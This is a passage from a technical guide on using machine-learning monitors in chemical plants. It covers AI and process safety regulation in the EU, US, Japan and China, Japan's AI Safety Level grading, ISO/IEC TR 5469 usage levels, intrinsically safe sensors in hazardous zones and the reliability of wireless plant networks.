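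The supplier decides a monitor's intended purpose, but the European Commission looks for that purpose in sales material as well as in instructions and technical documents. A supplier that advertises a monitor as a way to prevent explosions can't easily call it a maintenance aid in the manual.

Whether the condition about outside assessment is met depends on the equipment. The Pressure Equipment Directive sorts vessels into four categories by pressure, size and contents, and all but the lowest category require assessment by an outside body. A production reactor holding a hazardous fluid under pressure will often fall into one of the higher categories. ATEX equipment is also categorised, by how likely an explosive atmosphere is, and many items for the less hazardous areas need no outside assessment.

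The draft guidelines cover software sold separately, as an add-on or as a remote service, so selling the model without the vessel does not take it outside the Act. It is less clear whether a model that monitors a whole plant, reading data from fifty pumps and vessels, is a component of any one of them, and none of the Commission's examples deals with this case. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk in their own right, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but chemical production is not on that list. An owner should get the supplier's classification and the reasons for it in writing before buying.

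The July amendment also delayed the main requirements for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than originally planned, and from 2 December 2027 for the separate list of uses. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Once the rules apply, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the training data, document the system, and design it for human oversight and automatic logging.

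The amendment took machinery, which includes pumps, compressors and stirrers, out of the part of the AI Act where the full requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already requires outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether the phrase covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

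Systems on the market or in service before August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. This gives owners a reason to install early and then leave the model unchanged, which would be bad if the plant drifts and the model needs retraining. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will probably depend on how much it changes the system and what the supplier planned for, so the purchase contract should cover retraining.

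The owner may also acquire the supplier's duties if the plant builds its own model, or if it buys software meant for planning maintenance and connects it to a shutdown valve. The second case could easily happen gradually, as engineers find that the predictions are good and use them for more.

### United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) 1992 process safety standard requires companies to analyse the hazards of each covered process and revisit the analysis every five years. The analysis must consider ways to detect releases early, and the standard lists hydrocarbon sensors and process instruments with alarms as acceptable examples. The standard neither mentions nor excludes machine-learning models.

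The standard is more specific about maintenance. Its mechanical integrity requirements cover monitoring devices, sensors, alarms and interlocks. The company must inspect and test this equipment according to good engineering practice, record each result, and correct any deficiency before further use or in a safe and timely way. For a flow meter, a deficiency might be an error of more than 2%. The standard doesn't set a comparable limit for a learned model, so the model's owner would have to choose one, such as the number of staged faults the model may miss in a yearly test.

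Before changing a process, its equipment or its procedures, the company must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. Workers affected by the change need training before it starts. The only exception is a replacement in kind, meaning a part that meets the same design specification. The new level gauge at Toledo shows how much difference a seemingly similar part can make. A retrained model is even less likely to qualify for the exception, since retraining is meant to change what the model does.

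The standard leaves out many reactive chemicals. It covers flammable materials in large quantities and a list of specific substances. The CSB's 2002 study found that more than half of the reactive accidents it identified involved chemicals outside the federal process safety rules. The example reactor's chemicals could also fall outside these rules. Its owner would then still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but no specific duty to carry out a management-of-change review.

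The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme, the Risk Management Program, to protect people outside the plant. It covers about 12,000 facilities, according to Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. For the more hazardous processes, its requirements on instruments and changes closely follow OSHA's. A 2024 rule added further requirements, including backup power for monitoring equipment that helps to prevent or detect accidental releases. This matters for networked sensors because a sensor's battery is little use if the gateway loses power.

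Much of the 2024 rule may not last, because EPA proposed amending it on 24 February 2026 (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). One change would end existing facilities' duty to analyse safer technologies (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). EPA expects the amendments to save companies about $240 million a year and wants its rules to match OSHA's more closely. Minovi, who has campaigned for stronger rules for six years, compares the repeated changes to a game of ping-pong with people's lives at stake.

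*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, published by the law firm Spencer Fane in August 2026, says that the comment period had closed and a final rule was due later that year. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says the proposal would change several duties now due to begin in May 2027. A monitor may stay in service for 15 years and outlast several versions of the rule. Backup power is cheap compared with the rest of the installation, so it makes sense to include it whatever EPA decides.

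The future of the CSB is also uncertain. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026), published in June after a fatal storage tank failure in Longview, Washington, reported on the administration's earlier attempt to abolish the board. The CSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't issue rules or fines, so closing it would not change an owner's duties to OSHA and EPA. But it would remove the main public source of detailed American accident investigations, just as plants begin to depend on software with almost no accident record.

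### Japan and China

Japan has the most specific official advice on machine-learning models in plants. Three government bodies, responsible for industry, fire safety and labour, published a guideline on the reliability of plant AI in 2020 and revised it in 2021. It uses a scale called the AI Safety Level to grade how strictly a model must avoid dangerous errors. The guideline is voluntary, and owners who follow it must still meet the ordinary safety laws.

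Japan gives operators incentives to use sensors and data analysis as part of advanced safety management. In 2017 it created a special certification that let qualifying operators run high-pressure gas equipment for up to eight years between shutdowns, compared with four for ordinary certified operators. Under a revised High Pressure Gas Safety Act, in force since December 2023, operators who qualify can do more of their own inspections and no longer need advance permission for some changes. To qualify, they have to show commitment from senior management, advanced risk management, use of technology and protection against cyberattacks.

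This gives companies a good reason to install monitors, but it also makes safety depend more on them. If a plant opens a vessel for inspection every eight years instead of every four, a corrosion monitor may be the only way to detect a thinning wall between inspections. A model installed as a useful extra could become a safeguard without any change to its software. An operator applying for longer intervals should therefore have evidence of what the monitor misses, as well as proof that the plant has one.

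China specifies much more directly what plants must install. Rules from 2011 cover "major hazard sources", meaning units that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals. Each unit must have a system that continuously measures temperature, pressure, level, flow and similar quantities, detects leaks of flammable or toxic gas, raises alarms and can send the data elsewhere. Plants must keep the electronic records for at least 30 days. Units in the two most hazardous of the four classes also need an emergency shutdown function, and any of these that hold toxic or liquefied gases need an independent SIS.

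From about 2019, China's Ministry of Emergency Management connected these measurements to a national early-warning system. By the early 2020s the system covered roughly 7,000 companies and more than 20,000 major hazard sources. A programme for 2021–2023 promoted further industrial networking and analysis at chemical sites. No other country appears to have connected hazardous plants to its regulator on this scale. China has since been moving its hazardous-chemicals rules into a national law, so plant owners there will need to consult the current text.

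Those totals measure how many sites sent data, and there seems to be no official miss rate or false-alarm rate. Legislators were evidently worried about sites tampering with their monitors. In 2021 China's revised Work Safety Law banned companies from switching off safety monitors and alarms or falsifying their data, and an amendment to the criminal law made this a crime when it creates a real danger of a serious accident. Coal mines with doctored gas sensors were a well-known example. The 30-day minimum for keeping records is also short, and at Buncefield it would have lost most of the history of the sticking gauge.

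### Who learns of a missed detection

In Britain, companies must report deaths, certain injuries and a list of dangerous occurrences, such as the failure of a pressure vessel or a large release of flammable liquid. If a reactor's cooling fails and the monitor shows nothing unusual, but the trip shuts the feed valve in time, the company would not normally have to report it under these regulations. HSE plans a public consultation in 2026/27 on changing them, including what people want from a digital reporting service. The consultation would be a good opportunity to ask for a simple way to report failures of learned monitors, even when nobody was hurt.

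American companies must notify the CSB within eight hours of a release serious enough for the board to investigate, but this rule doesn't cover a trip that prevented a release. OSHA's standard requires companies to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, and to keep the report for five years. A loss of cooling on a reactor that can explode should meet that test if the standard covers the process. Seveso III also expects operators to have procedures for investigating near misses, particularly those in which protective measures failed.

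The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. But a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so a problem that the monitoring system missed but the safety trip caught would not count. As a result, companies won't hear about most of the failures at other plants that they could learn from. Owners can partly make up for this with a contract that requires the supplier to share the misses its other customers report.

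### Equipment or argument

China's rules on major hazard sources mostly prescribe equipment, while Britain requires companies to argue in a safety report that their plants are safe. The other systems combine the two approaches. OSHA's standard, for instance, prescribes a set of procedures but lets the company decide which instruments it needs.

Prescribing equipment has advantages. An inspector can check in a morning whether a tank has a gas detector, and a small company does not need specialists to work out what to buy. A government can also act quickly, as China did. A fixed rule is also harder to avoid through argument. At Texas City, listing the level instruments as a safeguard in a hazard review did not make anyone maintain them.

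Regulators may not yet know what to prescribe for a new technology. If a rule only required AI monitoring on every reactor, a plant could comply with a model trained on years of bad start-ups, or with one whose output nobody checks. A more detailed rule might fix the choice of sensors or algorithm just before better ones become available. Regulators can avoid these problems by asking the owner to explain why a particular monitor is good enough for a particular reactor. If the evidence is weak, the owner can make a smaller claim, for example that the monitor gives useful warnings but the plant remains safe without it.

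Someone must also be able to judge the safety arguments. "Reasonably practicable" is easiest to apply where there is established good practice to compare with, but there is little for learned monitors. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but no requirements that a plant could be certified against. A confident, well-written safety case can be wrong, but an inspector may find it hard to reject one if it is long and the supplier won't disclose the training data.

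For now, regulators should probably prescribe the parts that engineers already understand and ask the owner to justify relying on the model. A regulator could require a trip that works without the monitor, a display that shows when data are stale, and at least a year of stored inputs and outputs. None of these requirements depends on which algorithm the owner chooses. The owner would then have to justify only the plant's extra reliance on the model, and the regulator could refuse that reliance without making the plant remove a monitor that may still be useful.

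## Deciding what the monitor may be relied on to do

The danger of a wrong prediction from a machine-learning model of pump wear depends on how the plant uses it. If the model only suggests which pump to look at next, a wrong prediction wastes a technician's time or leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the model. If managers cancel the pump's inspections because the model shows no wear, a wrong prediction can lead to an accident. So before buying sensors or training a model, the owner has to decide what people and equipment will do with the output, and what will still protect the plant when the output is wrong.

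### Jobs that learned models do today

HSE researchers Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what British industry uses AI for. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, they collected examples from HSE staff and from an anonymous online survey, which ran mainly on LinkedIn between August and November 2024. After removing 47 duplicates, wish lists and other invalid entries, they had 247 uses from 14 sectors. They then used software to sort the descriptions into categories, and it got about 84% right in a sample of 100.

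| Category | Share of the 247 uses |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management, such as drafting risk assessments | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Monitoring of workers, for example by camera | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

The control category also includes driverless vehicles, robots, drones and the analysis of process data, and much of what it counts came from construction, logistics and manufacturing, so the figure does not mean that AI runs one chemical plant in five. These figures therefore conflict less than they seem to with the IChemE roundtable, whose participants thought AI was common in monitoring and rare in control. The maintenance figure is probably too low. The researchers defined maintenance to include automated inspection, yet a finer sorting of the same data put drone inspections alone at 6.1%.

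The survey's respondents chose to take part and described their own systems, and some did not know what technology they had bought. Chambers and colleagues warn that the sample is not statistically representative, so it is more useful for identifying uses than for estimating how common they are. About a quarter of the entries involved generating safety documents, often with language models, which national cyber agencies advise against using to make safety decisions. Another reported use was a model that adjusts fill-level limits as conditions change. After Texas City, owners should be wary of this use, because changing a limit can weaken a safeguard even if the model does not control any valves.

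*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes five typical uses of AI in plants. The council's companion document, *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), presents seven development projects. The uses differ most in how directly a wrong output affects the plant.

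Three of the five advise maintenance staff. One predicts the thickness of pipe walls, another grades corrosion in photographs, and the third estimates how far equipment has deteriorated. In a project by the automation company Yokogawa, one model estimates a pipe's present wall thickness from flow, temperature and pressure, and a second projects it 30 days ahead. An engineer also looks at other sensor data before deciding whether to measure the pipe, so more would have to go wrong before a wrong estimate hurt anyone.

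The fourth use is early warning, which is the job of the reactor's monitor. Such a model is meant to detect problems that would otherwise become apparent 20 minutes to a few days later. The engineering firm Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil developed one that predicts a sensor's value from other readings, much like the simplest detector described earlier, and shows the operator which part of the process looks abnormal. The operator decides whether to change the operation or repair an instrument, and the existing alarms and shutdown system stay in place. Errors in this use can affect the plant more directly, since the operator may act on a false warning within minutes or do nothing because no warning came.

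The fifth use, optimising operation, can put the model in direct control. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks designed a model whose settings go to the plant without an operator's approval. For safety, they required that the settings stay within a range that is safe for the equipment and that the software report when the plant has moved outside the conditions in the training data. Engineers can enforce the first requirement with a fixed limit. The second is harder to meet, and the developers aimed only to keep that check's error rate below a certain level. Interlocks (automatic trips) and safety valves remain in place as backup.

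Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR started more cautiously, with a distillation column. Their model learned by trial and error on a simulator, and they tested it against a year of data from the real plant. In the 2021 design, an operator decided whether to use each setting it suggested. In March 2022 they announced that AI had controlled a column by itself for 35 consecutive days, adjusting valves that operators had previously worked by hand. This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a column in normal operation, but very little evidence of how it would handle an emergency. If something that called for a trip happened on the column once in ten years, like the reactor's loss of cooling, the trial had about a 1% chance of including one.

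### Turning a job into requirements

The Liaison Council asks owners to start with the whole system and work inwards. Owners begin by writing down the "quality in use", meaning what the people who use the system need from it. For the reactor, the operator might need to learn of failing cooling early enough to stop the feed, without spending half the shift checking false warnings.

The owner uses this to derive the "external quality", which is what the learned model itself must deliver. The first need becomes a requirement that the model rarely report normal operation while the cooling is failing. The second becomes a limit on false alarms. The guideline treats these separately because a missed detection can hurt people, while a false alarm mostly wastes time. It calls the first kind of requirement "risk avoidance" and grades it with an AI Safety Level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. It calls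 the second kind "performance" and grades it from 0 to 2, mainly by how strictly the owner requires it.

Errors in the pipe-thickness model affect either risk avoidance or performance, depending on their direction. If the model overestimates the wall's thickness, engineers may leave a dangerous pipe in service, so that error is a matter of risk avoidance. An underestimate leads to unnecessary work, which is a matter of performance. Averaging the two kinds of error together would hide the overestimates, which matter most.

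The last step is "internal quality", or how well the developers have done their work. Its eight parts cover the design of the data set, the data themselves, the model, and its upkeep in service. Each part has three levels of requirements. AISL 0.1 requires level 1, AISL 0.2 requires level 2, and AISL 1 requires level 3. If the performance grade requires a higher level, the developers must meet that one instead.

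Developers therefore satisfy an AISL by meeting each requirement or explaining why it doesn't apply, not by achieving a particular failure rate. The owner and supplier agree on numerical targets later. AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the levels 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are labels, not measurements, that divide up the range below it, where conventional software would need only ordinary quality control. For an early-warning model at level 1, the guideline doesn't require data from abnormal operation, as long as the normal data are thorough. That is realistic because plants record few failures, but it means that a model can meet the requirements without having been tested on a real loss of cooling.

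The guideline also covers only the learned model, not hardware failures, other software, cybersecurity or the management of change, so a supplier cannot claim an AISL for a whole monitor. A model graded 0.2 will still miss the fault if the flow meter has stuck or the gateway has lost power. The grade applies to one model in one plant, so an owner who installs the same model on a second reactor has to assess it again.

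### Severity and the chance to catch an error

To find the AISL, the owner first decides whether the plant needs a full SIL assessment, which determines how reliable its safety functions must be and how much of that reliability each part must provide. The plant normally needs one if standards such as IEC 61508 apply to the equipment. It does not if a recognised risk assessment has already confirmed that the plant is safe, for example because a HAZOP found no dangerous scenario that the model could cause or make worse. The assessment is also unnecessary if separate safeguards, developed to those standards, keep the plant safe whatever the model does.

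If either exception applies, or the standards do not cover the equipment, the owner can use a simpler table. Its rows show how bad the result of a wrong output could be, based on injury or financial damage, whichever is worse. Its columns show how much people can do about it.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output acts directly on operation or maintenance | Model decides, a person confirms | Model only informs, a person decides |
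|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | * | * | * |
| Injury that needs treatment, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| A scratch, or smaller direct damage | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but people can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A star means that the simple method is not good enough. The owner must then either carry out the full SIL assessment or redesign the system and start again.

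Every cell in the top row has a star, so if a wrong output could kill someone, the owner has to do the assessment even if a person stands between the model and the plant, and even if the accident is rare. For simplicity, the table treats every event as likely, so the reactor's one loss of cooling in ten years counts the same as one a week.

Further down, the table perhaps gives too much weight to human checks, since a person can check a warning only if the model raises one. In a project by Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC, a model grades photographs of pipes as A (needs action), B (needs watching) or C (no problem). The Liaison Council notes that if engineers check only the pipes graded A and B, the C grades take effect without human confirmation. For the pipes graded C, the system then falls in the left-hand column, where the requirements are strictest. The developers avoided this by keeping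 the ordinary inspection patrols running alongside the model.

The reactor's monitor has the same weakness, but it is more serious there because no patrol checks for a cooling failure and the operator may have only ten minutes to act. The table shows who makes the final decision, but not whether that person has the time or the information to see that the model is wrong. An owner should consider both questions before choosing a column.

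The owner can lower the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, by adding an "external safety mechanism", which is ordinary hardware or software that continuously monitors the model's output and limits or overrides it. Its designers must base it on a SIL assessment. On the reactor, it might be a fixed rule that raises a warning whenever water flow falls below a set value, even if the model's output indicates normal operation. JGC, another engineering firm, used an existing corrosion formula this way alongside a model that predicts corrosion. A trip does not count as an external safety mechanism because it acts on the plant, not on the model's output. Under the table's notes, the owner can make this reduction only where no star applies.

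Using two learned models to check each other does not justify a reduction either. The Liaison Council considers it difficult, for now, to show that several models together are more reliable than one, and treats a group of models that vote as a single model. That seems right for a chemical plant, because models trained on the same twenty years of records have the same gaps and may well miss the same fault.

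When a full SIL assessment is necessary, it has three possible outcomes for the model. If the plant needs no safety function from the model, the model has no SIL, and its AISL is the value in the table, or 0.2 if the cell has a star. If the model is given a SIL 1 function, it has AISL 1. If it is given SIL 2 or higher, the guideline forbids the design, and the owner must move the safety function to something else. The Council based this ban on the state of international discussions in March 2021 and said it would revisit the ban.

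Meeting AISL 1 does not certify a model as SIL 1. The developers still have to comply with IEC 61508, which is much harder because they cannot write down in advance the rule the model will follow. A supplier who offers an "AISL 1 model" as a ready-made SIL 1 safeguard has misread the guideline.

### The reactor and the pipe

Suppose the reactor's monitor warns the operator when cooling is failing, and the trip has its own flow and temperature sensors. A missed warning could lead to a runaway that kills people, which puts the model in the top row, so the owner must do a SIL assessment. If the assessment shows that the trip and the relief valve reduce the risk enough without the monitor, the model has no SIL. Because its cell has a star, the owner then grades the model AISL 0.2. The fixed rule for low flow is still worth having, but it can't reduce the grade to 0.1.

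AISL 0.2 looks like a better answer for this reactor than AISL 0, even with a trip in place. An owner could argue for AISL 0, which requires only standard quality control, because the guideline lets people judge severity after taking account of independent safeguards whose reliability they have confirmed. With the trip in place, the argument goes, a missed detection would only spoil a batch, so the model belongs in the bottom row. But a SIL 1 trip can fail as often as one time in ten, and when it fails the runaway is just as violent as it would be without the trip. The trip makes deaths less likely but doesn't make the accident less severe, and the rows measure severity.

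Suppose the owner wants to save money by removing the trip's sensors and letting the model close the feed valve. The model would then perform the trip's function and would have to meet the trip's SIL. If the trip was SIL 1, the model needs AISL 1 and compliance with IEC 61508. Leaving the model outside the SIS would not avoid these requirements, because the standards limit the risk reduction that can be claimed for any layer outside the SIS. If the trip was SIL 2, the guideline does not allow the change.

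The requirements for the pipe-thickness predictor are usually less strict. If the pipe carries something fairly harmless, so that a leak would cause no injury worse than a scratch and cost less than 10 million yen, a model that only informs an engineer needs AISL 0.1. A properly designed corrosion formula that runs all the time could lower that to AISL 0. The engineer also has weeks to compare the prediction with other evidence and can settle any doubt by measuring the wall, whereas nobody can make equivalent checks during a runaway reaction.

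The guideline's own case study concerns more dangerous piping, at the top of a refinery's distillation column, where corrosion is unavoidable. Yokogawa trained its predictive model on regular pipe-wall measurements at 20 locations over two years. A leak of hot hydrocarbons there could kill, so the model belongs in the top row even though it only gives advice. The safeguard is the measuring programme. A wrong prediction leaves engineers no worse off if they continue the programme and use the model to decide where to take extra measurements. If they use the model to skip measurements, they are relying on it as the safeguard, even if it was bought as an advisory tool.

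It helps to write the decision down in words an operator can understand. For the reactor, it might read: "This monitor may give extra warning of failing cooling. The trip protects the reactor if the monitor gives no warning. Nobody may delay a pump inspection or bypass the trip because the monitor shows normal operation." The last sentence matters most, because people tend to start relying on a monitor in this way without anyone deciding that they should.

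### The international scheme

Japan's table starts from the consequences of an error, whereas the international technical report TR 5469 starts from where the AI sits in relation to the safety system. The report fills a gap in the established functional safety standards, which do not deal with AI and in some cases forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out six usage levels, which apply to the reactor as follows.

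| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model triggers the trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model checks the trip's sensors for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps engineers choose the temperature limit |
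| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model warns the operator of failing cooling |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model predicts yield on a separate computer |

The difference between B1 and B2 is again whether automatic decisions are possible.

A second scale grades the technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it. They are enough for Class I, only partly enough for Class II, and do not work for Class III. A heat balance whose coefficients come from plant data might qualify as Class I, since it rests on known physics and an engineer can read it. A large neural network trained on every sensor in the plant is more likely to be Class II or III. This gives an owner a reason to prefer the simpler model when both detect the fault about equally well.

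Levels C and D are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI adviser for crews who load compressed hydrogen onto ships. When hydrogen leaks into a closed room, one model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the concentration becomes flammable and triggers the emergency shutdown. The researchers class the adviser as level D because the shutdown runs on conventional logic and works whatever the AI predicts.

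By the draft's definitions it looks more like level C. The draft's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the purpose of this one is to prevent emergency shutdowns. The researchers accept that faults in the parts that check the AI could cause unnecessary action, but argue that safety would not suffer because the shutdown is independent. The shutdown's logic is independent, but in their design it can use the same sensors as the AI. A bad sensor could then mislead the operators and disable the shutdown at the same time, a common-cause failure that level D is supposed to exclude.

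The reactor's monitor is level C for the same reason. If it works, it should reduce the number of trips, though false warnings may add some. An owner who wants to claim level D should have to show that neither the model nor its sensors, network or power supply can affect the trip. Few early-warning monitors will pass, because a warning is useful only if it changes how the plant is run.

Flehmig and colleagues still offer a useful pattern for such an adviser. One component checks the format, range and integrity of incoming data before they reach the model. Another checks for inputs unlike the training data and for odd behaviour inside the model, and reports to a human supervisor who can override the output. The researchers tested the forecasts on an open data set of hydrogen releases in an experimental channel. The average error in concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision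 of 0.01. They have not yet shown that the adviser works on a ship, or that operators make better decisions with it.

TR 5469 remains guidance even in India, where the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). If a supplier says that a monitor "follows TR 5469", the owner should ask for the usage level, the technology class and the reasons for both.

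A successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements. These will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which became an official project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 will add to IEC 61508, not replace it. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026. An owner who signs a contract now should not promise compliance with a text that may change, but can ask the supplier to compare the monitor with the final version when it is published.

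### Whether a monitor that nobody relies on is worth having

One plant owner interviewed for the Japanese guideline said that AI is used only on unimportant equipment because nobody has assessed it well enough to trust it with important equipment. The owner added that AI may then have no use, since unimportant equipment may not need maintenance.

The Liaison Council answers that a model does not have to be perfect if other systems keep the plant safe. The owner is confusing how important the equipment is with how much the plant relies on the model. A monitor can watch the site's most dangerous reactor at AISL 0.2, as long as the trip would still work without the monitor. The monitor can then find one worn pump a week early and miss the next, and the miss leaves the plant as safe as it was before the monitor was installed.

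This is a good answer on safety, but only a partial one on cost. Suppose a trip costs £100,000 in lost product and cleaning, and the monitor lets operators prevent half of the trips that follow a loss of cooling. With one loss of cooling in ten years, it saves £5,000 a year, which may not cover its upkeep. A model that watches 200 pumps, each of which fails unexpectedly once in five years at a cost of £10,000, saves £80,000 a year even if it prevents only a fifth of those failures. The owner was therefore partly right, because a monitor that nobody relies on saves little when failures are rare. But it can pay for itself without carrying any safety function if failures are common, and the plant will also learn much sooner how often it misses them.

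The objection is strongest where the savings come from doing less work. Part of the case for predicting pipe thickness is that engineers can skip unnecessary inspections and replacements, but on a dangerous pipe they can't do that without relying on the model. Another owner told the interviewers that it takes a very long time to agree internally on using AI for inspections that depart from the standard method, because the company must justify the change to the authorities. The delay is frustrating, but a company probably can't responsibly avoid it.

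A trial on unimportant equipment is useful for checking that the sensors stay connected, that staff understand the display and that somebody responds to warnings. But a good record on water pumps reveals little about how often the model would miss a failure of the reactor's cooling. A better trial would run the monitor on the reactor itself, with every existing safeguard and inspection still in place, and record what the monitor catches and misses. If the owner later wants to drop an inspection, they will have some evidence from the reactor, though perhaps not enough to justify dropping it.

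## Installing networked sensors in a hazardous area

A sensor can cause an accident by igniting a leak, even if nobody relies on its monitoring system for safety. A hot component or a very small spark can ignite the leak. The most easily ignited mixtures of air and common hydrocarbon vapours need a spark of only about a quarter of a millijoule, and hydrogen needs roughly a tenth of that.

### Keeping the sensor from igniting a leak

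British law requires employers to work out where a flammable atmosphere may form and record those places as zones. HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources* links each zone to a category of equipment. The hours in the table are common rules of thumb that no authority has officially adopted.

| Zone | When flammable gas is present | Hours per year | Equipment category |
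|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuously or for long periods | More than 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | Probably at times in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | Rarely, and only briefly | Less than 10 | 3 |

The equipment also needs a temperature class. For example, a vapour that ignites at 150°C requires class T4 equipment, whose surfaces get no hotter than 135°C.

Zones cover foreseeable leaks but not catastrophic failures, such as a burst vessel. A large release could reach an uncertified sensor in an area marked as safe, which is a reason to buy certified sensors for places just outside a zone too. Declaring everything zone 1 causes other problems. HSE describes a proposal to do this for an aircraft hangar, which made it hard to find a certified machine for regular floor cleaning. HSE advised against writing an exception for an ordinary machine and recommended assessing the zones more realistically.

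Most small sensors rely on intrinsic safety, which keeps the energy in the circuit too low to ignite the gas. A capacitor, for example, stores energy equal to ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. At 24 volts, a 10-microfarad capacitor holds about 2.9 millijoules, more than ten times the energy needed to ignite a hydrocarbon vapour. At 5 volts, it holds about 0.13 millijoules. Designers also limit the current, and they have to assume that parts will fail. Equipment marked "ia", which HSE lists for zone 0, must stay safe with two faults, while "ib" equipment, listed for zone 1, must stay safe with one.

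A wired sensor can get its power through a barrier, installed in a safe area, that limits the energy entering the cable. A wireless sensor has its battery inside the hazardous area, so the battery pack itself has to limit the current, even in a short circuit. Workers can safely replace some packs without taking the sensor out of the hazardous area. According to Offshore Technology, the battery of the GS01 wireless gas detector can be replaced in zone 1. For any other device, the certificate should state whether replacement in the zone is allowed and which battery to use.

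Devices that need more power are harder to protect this way. A fixed camera usually goes in a flameproof enclosure, which contains an explosion inside it, but the protection ends when somebody opens the lid. Phones and tablets need their own certificates, and staff should keep ordinary chargers and accessories out of the zone. An ordinary drone has powerful motors and a large battery, so it should stay outside the zones unless staff have isolated the plant, tested for gas and issued a permit. Adding a gas detector that cuts the motors would not solve the problem, because the drone would fall. HSE also found similar systems on sale for vehicles without any claim that they met the explosion rules.

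### How well the radio works

WirelessHART and ISA100.11a are the main radio standards designed for process plants. Both support mesh networks, in which devices pass on their neighbours' messages, so a reading can reach the gateway by several routes. *Wireless Instrumentation for Safety Critical Systems* (Petersen and Aakvaag, 2015) describes how both standards divide time into slots of about 10 milliseconds and normally reserve each slot for one sender and one receiver. The receiver confirms each message. If no confirmation arrives, the sender tries again in its next slot, perhaps by another route. The devices also keep changing radio channel, so interference on one channel does not block every attempt.

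Results from real sites are mostly good. In *Wireless sensor network installed on a North Sea platform*, Carlsen, Skavhaug and colleagues (2009) used 13 temperature sensors to detect oil wells that had stopped flowing. Each sensor sent a reading every 30 seconds over a network that was a close forerunner of WirelessHART. Between 3% and 5% of transmissions were repeats, but the control system recorded no lost data in four weeks. Two distant sensors had delays of more than two seconds, up to 4.8 seconds, until the installers added a second gateway.

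Mark Nixon, a research director at the automation company Emerson, reported similar delays for WirelessHART in Control Global's *The ins and outs of wireless instrumentation* (2020). He found that 64% of messages arrived on the first try and 23% on the second, while the rest took three to five tries. The average delay was 0.4 seconds, though a few messages took four seconds.

O'Donovan, Brown and colleagues report less reassuring results from an oil refinery in Sines, Portugal, in *The GINSENG System for Wireless Monitoring and Control*. They ran two networks of 12 sensors for two weeks, with readings every second. Messages arrived within about a second, and most sensors lost very few. But after a few days two sensors began losing many messages in long bursts, and the researchers could see no cause. Each network stayed on one channel, so WirelessHART, which switches between channels, might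 have done better. Switching helps less if something blocks the path at every frequency, as new scaffolding might.

These bursts matter because reliability calculations often assume that losses are independent. Petersen and Aakvaag estimate the chance that N attempts in a row all fail as

P = (f + p(1 − f))ᴺ

where p is the chance of losing a message on a clear channel and f is the chance that the channel is blocked. With p at 1%, no blocked channels and four attempts, P is one in 100 million. If one channel in ten is blocked, it rises to about one in 7,000. In a long burst, P could be close to one.

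Suppliers' figures also need checking. Analog Devices' *Verifying SmartMesh IP >99.999% Data Reliability for Industrial Internet of Things Applications* reports that a test network of 100 devices lost only 56 of 43.8 million messages in 27 days. But at the stated rate of one message per device every 30 seconds, the network would have sent only 7.8 million messages in that time. At least one of the published settings must therefore be wrong or incomplete, though the network may well be excellent.

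A few rules from the WirelessHART engineering guidelines, which Nixon's article reproduces, can help a buyer get a reliable network. Each device should have at least three neighbours in range, and at least five devices should be in range of the gateway. Where equipment is densely packed, the range is about 30 metres. Someone also has to control the site's Wi-Fi, because it uses the same frequency band as WirelessHART.

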